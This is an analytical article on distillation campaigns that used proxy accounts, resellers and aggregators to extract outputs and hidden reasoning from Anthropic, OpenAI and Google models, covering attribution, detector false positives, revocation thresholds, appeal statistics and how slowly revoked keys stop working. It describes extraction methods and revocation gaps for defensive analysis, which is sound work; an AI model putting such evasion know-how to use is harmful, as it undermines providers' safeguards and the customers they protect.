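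Now suppose a cluster has 100 such accounts, and the question is whether the whole cluster is a campaign. If the accounts are independent pieces of evidence, the provider can multiply their factors:

1.2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 83 million

Even if the odds of a campaign started at one to a million, they would now be 83 to 1 in favour, a probability of almost 99%.

This works only if the accounts are independent, meaning that in an honest cluster, one account looking suspicious would not make the next more likely to look suspicious. Accounts from a university course don't meet that condition. A hundred students with the same assignment may all ask for step-by-step solutions to similar problems in the same week. Because the assignment explains all their requests, once the provider has seen one student's, the other 99 add almost no evidence and the factor stays close to 1.2.

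A lawful reseller has the same effect. A software firm might build one product on a hosted model and set up a separate account for each of the 100 shops that buy it. The accounts would share a payment card, a template and a software version, and anything odd about the product would show up in all 100.

Weaker dependence also does a lot of damage. In a simple statistical model, where each account has a suspicion score that follows a bell curve and every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, n accounts are worth only

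n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 accounts are worth about nine, and the factor of 83 million falls to about 5. With a correlation of 0.01, which a provider would struggle to notice in its data, they are worth about 50 and the factor is about 9,500. A provider that ignored a correlation this small would overstate its evidence almost 9,000 times.

Ties between accounts suggest that the accounts are not independent. If 100 accounts share a card and send the same template, they very probably belong to one organisation, but that organisation could be a university or a reseller. Even strong ties don't show what the owner is doing. To judge that, the provider needs evidence that an honest organisation would be unlikely to produce, such as false identities, stolen cards, or a total volume far beyond what any course could use. A university's name on the accounts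 isn't enough to clear them, since in February Anthropic listed educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups as the routes that people most often abused to set up fraudulent accounts.

### The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

In its first disclosure, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic gave no start dates for the three campaigns and did not say how long any of them ran before it intervened. It did say that it detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Moonshot used several types of account and reached Claude by several routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as one operation.

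By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Alibaba's was the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total for the three campaigns in the February disclosure. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months. It counted over 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times DeepSeek's February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, since Anthropic could count only the exchanges it had linked.

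Anthropic states that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted all the operations in the September report, but again does not say how long each disruption took. Delay matters at this scale because, at its peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba could collect in six days as much as the three laboratories in the February disclosure had collected in total.

According to OpenAI's account of its own case, published on 30 September, the activity began at a low volume on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the cluster. That is 27 days after the first requests and four days after the start of the peak. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, but The Tribune reports only that it began then. OpenAI may have watched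 the campaign grow for more than three weeks, or it may have noticed the peak and found the earlier requests in its records afterwards, which would mean a much faster response.

Both companies reported that operators were trying to obtain the models' hidden reasoning. The 16,000 requests OpenAI reported were attempts that did not necessarily succeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That figure is therefore narrower than Anthropic's totals, which cover all the traffic the company attributed to a laboratory.

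The July cluster was large but apparently not exceptional. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI said in November its weekly actions against distillation campaigns in 2026 had affected thousands to tens of thousands of accounts, and that the pace had risen considerably over the summer. Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*.

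Google has described similar activity against its Gemini models. Early in 2026 it reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests, which The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* called massive. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, some campaigns exceeded 100 million prompts by September, and their operators rotated queries across thousands of fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials.

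### Who was behind the accounts

Naming the company behind a cluster requires another inference, and the evidence for it is harder for outsiders to judge. In February, Anthropic claimed "high confidence" for all three attributions. It cited matching internet addresses, request metadata, signs in the infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with its public product plans.

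The metadata is probably the strongest of this evidence, because an unrelated operator would have little reason to send details matching a Moonshot employee's profile unless it wanted to frame the company. The product plans are weaker evidence, since many laboratories were working on coding models at the time. The partners' confirmation is strong evidence if they identified the same company on their own, but much weaker if they were searching for addresses that Anthropic had given them. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check how the partners identified the company.

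Resellers make attribution harder. In Alibaba's second pool, some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that relied only on addresses and payment details would have found the reseller but might have blamed one laboratory for another's traffic. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that its purpose was to collect exchanges for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also offer only those models because customers in China can't buy them directly.

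OpenAI was more cautious in its attribution but published less to support it. It said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor, and attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot. Johnson points out that the post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for this attribution, and OpenAI told Johnson that it was not sharing more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot or which models they had targeted. Without the number of linked users, readers cannot tell whether the core cluster was most of the 15,000 users or a few dozen.

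The security argument has some merit, because an operator who learns which detail exposed the campaign can change that detail. But Anthropic's February post named the kinds of evidence behind each attribution without revealing much that an operator could use, and OpenAI could probably have done the same.

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the following week the White House accused it of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked in July about possible copying of OpenAI's models and said it was "too early" to judge.

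China's Ministry of Commerce has also rejected the accusations. It responded to the one against Moonshot in July by arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The ministry replied on 9 September that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

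Moonshot's denial came before both September disclosures and concerned only the origin of one model. It doesn't address whether people at Moonshot ran fraudulent accounts, which they could have done even if the extracted data contributed little to Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report does not settle Kimi K3's origin, because it says the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of Claude models, while the White House's accusation was about Fable.

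Two companies with separate records both accused Moonshot in September, which makes the accusation more likely to be correct. But by then they had been sharing information about distillation for months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accusations would be. The evidence that large coordinated campaigns took place is stronger than the evidence about who directed them, because the companies observed the traffic directly but had to infer who was behind it.

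A provider can revoke access without knowing which organisation is behind the accounts, because accounts with false names and stolen cards break its rules whoever is using them. Anthropic says it still tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can take wider action than banning them individually. This matters when new accounts may replace the banned ones within hours. A mistaken attribution would do the most harm outside the provider's own systems, for example if a government relied on it to impose sanctions.

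### What one provider cannot see

A provider can link only the accounts it has records of. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies spread their operations over several model providers, cloud companies and aggregators (services that offer many companies' models through one API) so that nobody sees the whole campaign. Aggregators also automatically obscure who is sending a request. A provider may then see one customer sending prompts from thousands of unrelated people, with an extractor's prompts among them.

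Each provider may see only part of an extraction campaign. In one of its campaigns, Zhipu wrote cybersecurity exercises, had another American laboratory's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The other laboratory would have seen someone solving exercises, and Anthropic would have seen someone grading answers. Both are common uses of a model, but together they look much more like distillation.

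Some extraction leaves no suspicious account. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people may have been ordinary users of an app that saved their conversations without asking. Linking accounts could lead Anthropic to the app, but SenseTime didn't need an account to get the transcripts.

Providers have therefore begun to exchange indicators, details such as internet addresses that another company can search for in its own records. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Claw Times summarised a Bloomberg report of 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part,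 while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign with the Forum and through government channels, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services. A cloud company can be especially helpful because it may know who pays for an account when the model's developer sees only its requests.

The US government has encouraged this exchange. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum calling for more information sharing between companies and the government. The memorandum, as quoted by ASIS International, described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls. In September, the NSA, CISA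 and FBI went further and recommended that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators correlate activity across their services.

The exact information the companies exchange about distillation isn't public. Anthropic's September report lists indicators for another case, a network of fake dating apps: an internet address, a server and the names of the apps. It has no such list for the distillation campaigns. Indicators like these go out of date when an operator changes its addresses.

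Competition law may limit what information AI companies can share with each other. In April, the companies were unsure how much antitrust guidance allowed them to share, according to The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*. Rivals that agree on whom to cut off could be accused of organising a boycott. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for an information-sharing centre that would deal partly with distillation.

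Sharing information would have been useful again in early December, when distillers were reportedly moving to Google's new Gemini 4 models because Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened their defences. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*, relaying a report by The Information, Google DeepMind noticed an unusual surge in demand that fitted the pattern of distillation by Chinese companies, and Google began banning suspicious accounts. With only their own records, Anthropic might have concluded that some of these distillers had given up, and Google might have attributed part of the surge to a successful launch.

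A shared indicator can also spread a mistake. If Anthropic wrongly flags a lawful reseller's address, and OpenAI and Google block it solely because of that flag, a fourth provider may count three confirmations when only Anthropic has assessed the address. To avoid this, each provider sharing an indicator would have to say where the indicator came from and whether the provider had found any evidence of its own.

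## False alarms and the threshold for cutting access

False alarms are common even when a detector is accurate, because a large provider has far more honest customers than extractors. Suppose 10,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to extraction campaigns, and its detector flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 campaign accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be honest.

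| | Campaign accounts | Honest accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 9,990 | 18,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,980,010 | 9,981,010 |
| All accounts | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 18,990 flagged accounts are extracting data, so the detector's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 47%. A provider that revoked every flagged account would cut off more honest customers than extractors.

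The flag is still strong evidence, because a campaign account is 900 times as likely as an honest one to get it (90% against 0.1%). It raises the odds that an account belongs to a campaign from 1:999 to 900:999, which is slightly below even only because the starting odds were so low.

If π is the share of accounts that belong to campaigns, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate per honest account, then

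precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching more extractors hardly improves precision, which would be 50% even if the detector caught all 10,000. The false positive rate affects precision far more. At a rate of 0.01%, precision would be 90%, and at 1% it would be 8%.

The figure of 10,000 campaign accounts is an assumption, but a plausible one. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its February disclosure, and if that many were active at once, the precision would be 68%. Precision would also change over time as the number of campaign accounts changed. If the provider drove away nine-tenths of the 10,000, the same detector would catch 900 of the remaining 1,000 and still flag almost 10,000 honest customers, so its precision would be 8%. A provider that still based its response on last year's precision could then cut off mostly innocent people.

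### Flags on single requests

The 0.1% in this example is a share of honest accounts. Many detectors check requests one at a time, and a false positive rate of 0.1% per request has very different consequences. An honest customer who sends 10,000 requests should expect ten false flags. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If a detector wrongly flags a random 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests, a legitimate customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A company that uses the model to sort thousands of complaints a day would almost certainly be flagged in its first week, so a single flag can't justify revoking its access.

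The provider could wait for more flags before cutting access, such as 30 per 10,000 requests. If mistaken flags were independent, only about one in four million honest customers who send 10,000 requests would reach that limit. But mistakes are often far from independent, because a program sends the same template every time, so the limit is less safe than this figure suggests.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of developer documentation, describes classifiers on several Claude models that can decline a request and label it "reasoning_extraction". One common trigger is a prompt that tells the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" in its output. A developer might add such a field to the complaint sorter so that staff can see why a complaint went to the delivery department. A classifier triggered by the template could flag all 10,000 requests. An average false positive rate of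 0.1% could therefore mean that one customer in 1,000 has every request flagged while the rest have none.

Anthropic's published false-alarm rate of less than 0.1% is hard to apply to revocations. The Straits Times gives it for the "safety system" and The Tribune for the two-stage classifier, but neither specifies what it is a share of. The documentation describes classifiers that decline individual requests, so the rate probably means that they flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent requests. Neither report supports reading it as the share of honest customers who lose their accounts.

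Anthropic's documentation gives some indirect evidence about false alarms. The company says it charges for refused requests in categories where it measures low volumes of false positives. These include "reasoning_extraction" and "frontier_llm", which covers help with developing competing AI models. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, presumably because more of those are mistakes. But the rate of false positives for reasoning extraction could still be high. If few honest customers ask for written-out reasoning, the classifier could refuse most of them and still make few mistakes in total.

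A false refusal does less damage than a false revocation. A developer whose prompt triggers the reasoning classifier can reword it, which is impossible after losing the whole account. Anthropic invites anyone who still gets refusals to contact support with the request number. A false positive rate that is tolerable for refusing requests may therefore be much too high for revoking access.

OpenAI's published results measure how often attacks succeed rather than how often false alarms occur. According to Asianet Newsable, attempts to extract reasoning from the current request succeeded 22.9% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Asianet Newsable gives no false positive rate, and a system could reduce the attack success rate to 0% by refusing every request.

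According to its help page on appeals, Anthropic bases at least its warnings to API customers on continuing thresholds of violations across the whole API account, but it does not publish the thresholds. A sensible threshold would account for volume, since ten flags mean little in 10,000 requests but a great deal in 20. It would also treat a hundred flags on requests that share a template as closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

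### The decision rule

Whether a probability of 47% is enough to revoke access depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the account is extracting data, L the loss that revoking now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of cutting off an honest customer. If the provider revokes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it leaves the account alone, the expected cost is pL. Revoking is the better choice when

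pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this rule to four cases with illustrative costs.

| What the provider would cut | C | L | Revoke if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial account that nobody depends on | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| A small firm's account | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| A hospital's organisation | $500,000 | $5,000 | 99% |
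| A whole model, for everyone | $100 million | $1 million | 99% |

The detector's 47% would easily be enough to justify closing the trial account, but not quite enough for the small firm. The provider would need to be almost certain before cutting off the hospital. A single threshold for all customers would therefore be too high for throwaway accounts or too low for organisations that depend on the model.

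L covers only the extraction that revoking now would prevent, so it excludes answers the extractor has already saved and any it can still get through other accounts. Suppose the small firm's account really belongs to a campaign, and 80% of its work moves to other accounts within hours. L falls from $5,000 to $1,000, and the threshold rises from 50% to 83%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October filing for a sale of shares, warned that some users could return through replacement accounts.

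C depends heavily on how long a mistake lasts. The small firm may find an hour without the model a nuisance, but it could lose customers if the outage lasts two weeks. If a quick appeal cut C from $5,000 to $500, the threshold would fall from 50% to 9%. A provider that wants to act on weaker suspicion therefore has a practical reason to handle appeals quickly, apart from any legal duty.

Estimating L is harder. A provider can count exchanges, but the value of one more exchange to a rival laboratory depends on what the rival already has. The harm from a copied model without safeguards is even harder to express in dollars. Even with rough figures, the rule helps identify which disagreements matter. Two people who agree that an account is 60% likely to be an extractor can still disagree about revoking its access because one imagines wrongly cutting off a hobbyist and the other imagines wrongly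 cutting off a hospital.

They may also disagree about whose costs to include. The customer bears most of the cost of a wrongful revocation. If the provider counts only its own share, say $500 of the small firm's $5,000, it will revoke at 9% when it should wait for 50%. If it ignores the harm a copied model could do to other people, L will be too small and the threshold too high.

Providers also have a financial reason to hesitate, because extractors pay for their requests. EconoTimes reports that customers whose use broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate covers all kinds of violation and counts what the customers paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access. Anthropic expected the share to shrink after it expanded its enforcement in August and September. The Tribune reports that the company acknowledged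 turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. These figures suggest that Anthropic was willing to give up some income, but also show how much a less willing provider could earn by delaying enforcement.

### Flagged accounts, delay or a global cut

Precision is an average over all flagged accounts, so a provider can usually do better by looking at each account's score. Suppose 6,000 of the 18,990 flagged accounts have very high scores, and 95% of these, or 5,700, belong to campaigns. The remaining 3,300 campaign accounts make up about 25% of the other 12,990. If every account has the small firm's costs, the provider should revoke access for the first group immediately and leave the second group alone until it knows more.

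The provider can learn more by having staff review the second group. To compare the options, suppose each campaign account does its $5,000 of damage evenly over ten days, a review takes one day, and reviewers correctly judge 95% of campaign accounts and 95% of honest ones. Suppose too that withdrawing the model would cost each honest customer only about $10 on average, since most could manage without it for a while. These figures are illustrative, and the totals leave out the reviewers' pay.

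| Option | Loss from extraction | Cost to honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $50 million | None | $50 million |
| Revoke all flagged accounts now | $5 million | $50 million | $55 million |
| Revoke only the 6,000 strongest cases | $21.5 million | $1.5 million | $23 million |
| Review all flagged accounts, then revoke | $11.5 million | $2.5 million | $14 million |
| Revoke the strongest cases now and review the rest | $7.4 million | $3.9 million | $11.3 million |
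| Withdraw the model from everyone | None | $100 million | $100 million |

Revoking every flagged account is slightly worse than doing nothing, because the precision is just below the 50% threshold. The best option is to revoke access at once when the evidence is strong and spend a day checking when it is weak. Waiting a day on a strong case costs $500 × 95% = $475 on average and saves little, because few of those accounts belong to honest customers. Waiting on a weak case costs about $127 on average and usually spares an honest customer a $5,000 loss.

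Delay can do much more harm than this, because an operator who expects to lose an account soon has a strong reason to use it quickly. If a campaign account did all its damage on the first day, a one-day review would finish too late to prevent any of it.

Investigators sometimes learn more by waiting before cutting access. Anthropic, for example, followed MiniMax's campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. Watching can also reveal more accounts in a network. But the operator keeps collecting answers in the meantime, so waiting makes sense only if the provider expects finding those accounts to make up for the loss.

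The global cut does worst even though it stops all the extraction. The decision rule gave a threshold of 99% for withdrawing a model, with C at $100 million and L at $1 million, but even that is too lenient. The rule counts C only when the suspicion is wrong. This makes sense for one account, which belongs either to an extractor or to an honest customer. When a provider withdraws a whole model, honest customers lose it even if the suspicion is right. The provider pays C in either case, so the condition becomes

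pL > C

If data extraction would cause $1 million in losses and revoking access globally would cost $100 million, revocation would not be justified even if extraction were certain.

A global revocation could make sense if L were larger than C and the provider had no narrower way to stop the loss. For example, a newly discovered flaw might let anyone with an ordinary account recover a secret worth far more than a few days of service, using requests that the provider couldn't tell apart from normal ones. Even then, the provider might be able to keep the model running by fixing or turning off the faulty feature.

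OpenAI's response to the July campaign was closer to the selective option. According to The Tribune, it banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, tightened controls on new sign-ups, and closed a route that let someone holding another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents. The reported measures did not include withdrawing a model.

Some selective cuts also affect bystanders, such as a reseller's honest customers, who lose their service even when the reseller was certainly helping an extractor. If K is the total cost to these bystanders, the provider should revoke when

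pL > (1 − p)C + K

where C is now the cost if the reseller turns out to be honest, beyond what its customers lose in any case. A provider can reduce K by separating the accounts that carry extraction traffic from the others, as far as its records allow.

### Human review before revocation

Human review works like the second stage of Anthropic's jailbreak classifier, so a provider can use an extraction detector that flags accounts fairly readily if a flag leads only to a review. In the example, reviewers who judge 95% of both kinds of account correctly would confirm 8,550 of the 9,000 flagged campaign accounts and wrongly confirm about 500 of the 9,990 flagged honest ones, raising precision from 47% to 94%.

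That improvement depends on reviewers noticing things the detector missed. If they look only at the signals that triggered the flag, they will tend to agree with it. If they clear only half of the honest accounts, about 5,000 honest customers lose access and the precision is 63%. Reviewers of the complaint sorter should look beyond the request counts and fixed template that triggered the flag. They could look at the firm's website, check how it pays, read a sample of the complaints, or ask the firm what the program does.

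At ten minutes each, reviewing the 12,990 weaker cases would take 2,165 hours, so a provider that wanted to finish in a day would need about 270 people. Linking accounts into clusters reduces the work, since one decision can cover 500 accounts controlled by the same person or group. But a mistake then affects all 500, and honest users' accounts are probably the least likely of the weaker cases to belong to a cluster.

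A provider short of reviewers could use the decision rule to divide the work between software and people. Wrongly closing a trial account does little harm, so software could close suspected ones and mistakes could be corrected on appeal. Reviewers would then have more time for organisations with many users, a long payment history or a product that the public relies on. Some extractors would pose as such organisations to get gentler treatment, but keeping up a convincing business for months costs much more than opening another trial account.

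### The Belo case

Belo, a financial technology company in Argentina, lost more than 60 Claude accounts on 17 April 2026. In a notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic said that its automated systems had found "a high volume of signals associated with your account" that violated its usage policy, and that staff had reviewed the signals "to validate our system's findings".

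The notice did not say which rule Belo had broken. Pato Molina, a senior executive at Belo, said the company did not know, and complained that it could appeal only through a Google Form. The staff also lost their conversation histories and the connections they had set up between Claude and other software. Molina posted the notice on X, where it spread widely among developers.

Belo got its access back after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Molina wrote that it had apparently been a false positive. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company reversed the decision through its normal process or because of the bad publicity. Other users replied that they had been submitting the same form for months without success. These replies are weak evidence, since people with complaints are the most likely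 to answer such a post, but a smaller customer with fewer followers might well have waited longer than 15 hours.

Neither report links the suspension to suspected data extraction. The notice mentioned only the usage policy, which covers many kinds of misuse, so the case can't show how often distillation detectors flag honest companies. The accounts also seem to have been staff subscriptions to Claude rather than API keys used in a product. If Belo's customers had depended on the model, the 15-hour suspension would probably have harmed the company much more.

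Another possibility is that the detector caught a real violation. One employee might have sent requests that broke the rules, and Anthropic might have decided afterwards that this did not justify cutting off the other 60 or so. The mistake would then have been revoking everyone's access. Without an explanation from Anthropic, outsiders can't distinguish this from a false alarm.

The wording of the notice raises the possibility that the reviewers checked only whether the signals were real, and not whether an honest company could have produced them. If so, they could have confirmed that the system had counted correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion about Belo. This is speculation, but a provider could guard against such a mistake by requiring reviewers to write down the most likely innocent explanation and why they rejected it.

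If 60 people each lost half their output over an eight-hour day, at an illustrative $50 an hour, Belo would have lost roughly $12,000. With L still at $5,000, the provider should have been at least 71% sure before revoking access. It could have reduced Belo's loss by suspending one user at a time, or by asking Belo to explain the traffic first.

### Bans and successful appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, for all reasons combined, and how many appeals it receives and grants. The latest figures are in its *Transparency Hub* (2026), updated in July. Figures for the second half of 2025 are in its January 2026 update, and older figures are in its February 2025 and August 2025 updates.

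| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

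Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's detectors may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have handled appeals better or more generously. It may also have worked through a backlog, since it can decide an appeal months after the ban.

Anthropic's older and newer ban figures may not cover the same things. In 2025 Anthropic described the bans as enforcement of its usage policy. Since January 2026 the description has also included its terms of service and its restrictions on unsupported regions. If the count changed along with the description, some of the increase since 2024 comes from counting new kinds of ban.

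Neither percentage in the table is a false positive rate. For bans, that rate would be the number of honest accounts Anthropic banned divided by the total number of honest accounts, and Anthropic publishes neither number. The share of bans that Anthropic overturned is closer to a measure of precision, because it concerns mistakes among banned accounts, but it counts only the mistakes that someone appealed and Anthropic admitted.

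Many people with a good case may never appeal. Someone who used Claude occasionally might open an account with another provider instead. According to Anthropic's help page, users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form and should expect a longer wait than usual. Conversely, Anthropic may restore some accounts that did break the rules, by mistake or because it decides the ban was too severe.

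The number of missing appeals makes a large difference. If a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and g is the share of those appeals that succeed, and if Anthropic overturns only wrongful bans, then

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × g)

The published figures are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans, depending on how many wrongly banned users appealed and won. If all of them did, the 42,000 bans overturned in the first half of 2026 would be all the mistakes, or 0.37% of bans. If 20% appealed and half of those won, there would be 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7%. If only 5% appealed, with the same success rate, there would be 1.68 million, or nearly 15%.

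The number of bans also limits how much human review is likely to have taken place. Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending just one minute reviewing each account would have taken over 1,000 hours a day, or about 130 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Anthropic may well have had staff review organisations like Belo and closed large batches of fake accounts automatically, which would be reasonable. But the statistics don't separate the two, so a business customer can't use them to work out its own chance of a wrongful ban.

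Distillation probably accounts for a small part of these totals. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns when it announced its new defences in October. Even 100,000 would be less than 1% of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of the year. The detectors that look for distillation could therefore be much better or much worse than the others, and the overall success rate of appeals would hardly change.

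The comparison with OpenAI is limited because Asianet Newsable reports the company's weekly actions against distillation but not the number of appeals or reversals. If people appealed as often as they did at Anthropic in 2026, a week with 10,000 bans would produce about 350 appeals. The real number could be much lower, since an operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts may find it easier to open new ones than to appeal the bans. It could also be higher, because an appeal takes almost no effort to send and a program can write it.

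## How a revocation takes effect worldwide

When a provider revokes a customer's access, it changes a central record of who may use its models. Servers in many places handle the customer's requests, often using their own copies of that record, and some will keep answering until the change reaches them. The propagation delay is the time between the revocation and the moment the last server applies the change. In large cloud systems it ranges from a few seconds to a day.

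### From the central record to the last server

Revoking one key changes one entry in the record, but revoking a network of accounts can take thousands of changes. It is easy to miss something, such as a service account whose key still works after its creator has lost access. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, offers a kill switch for AI agents that requires an administrator to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The switch does not trigger automatically, so Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions ready. A model provider could save time by preparing one command that disables a cluster of accounts and all their keys.

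The change then has to spread to other data centres. Large services usually update their copies gradually, because making every server wait for all the others would slow down every request. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes to spread, but can take seven or longer. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives a delay of up to a day for changes to access policies and group membership, although Microsoft has cut it to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator who can't wait can revoke the user's sessions directly. Cutting off a known account is therefore likely to be faster than changing a general rule to exclude it.

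In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Joe Leon of the security company Aikido measured the delay for Google's API keys, including keys that give access to the Gemini models. In each trial, Leon deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Across ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another.

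Success rates also varied by location. In five more trials, Leon sent requests from machines in the United States, Europe and Asia at the same time. Over the whole period, the median success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Asia. Leon couldn't determine the cause from outside Google, but suggested regional infrastructure, routing or caching as possible explanations.

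A server that has just checked a key may cache the result, which means saving it and reusing it instead of checking again. If the server keeps results for five minutes, a key it checked one second before the revocation will work there for almost five more minutes. The provider can keep results for a shorter time, which requires more lookups, or send the servers a message to discard them.

Google closed Leon's report without a fix, apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system rather than a security flaw. But Google's newer type of Gemini key stopped working about a minute after deletion, and its service account keys after about five seconds. All three types of key rely on Google's worldwide systems, so their size alone does not explain a 23-minute delay.

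### Tokens that stay valid

Some programs use OAuth instead of sending a standing key with each request. In this widely adopted standard, a program gets an access token that works for a limited time and a refresh token that it can use to get a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, extends OAuth with a way to cancel both kinds of token.

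How fast a revocation takes effect depends on the kind of access token. One kind is only a reference, so a server that receives it must check with the issuer to find out what the token permits. An ordinary API key works in much the same way, since it is a random string that a server has to look up. The other kind is self-contained. It carries its permissions, its expiry time and a digital signature that lets a server verify it without contacting any other system. A server will therefore keep accepting a self-contained token until it expires, unless the server receives notice that the token has been revoked.

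RFC 7009 requires services to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A customer whose refresh token has been revoked may therefore keep access until the current access token expires. Similarly, an AI agent disabled with Okta's three-part switch can't get new tokens, but the tokens it already holds stay valid until they expire unless an administrator also revokes them.

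The standard also depends on the customer's cooperation, because the customer's program sends back its own token, for example when the user logs out or uninstalls it. To cut off an extractor, a provider needs its issuing service to notify the servers that accept tokens. In 2013 there was no standard way to do that, but the provider could choose between three methods.

A server can check a central list on every request. Revocation then takes effect as soon as the list changes, apart from any caching delay, but each request needs an extra lookup and the list must always be available.

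The provider can also issue tokens that expire quickly. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, so a user revoked at a random moment keeps access for half an hour on average and an hour at most. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but increase the number of renewals. A million programs need about 280 renewals a second with one-hour tokens and about 16,700 with one-minute tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without removing the risk.

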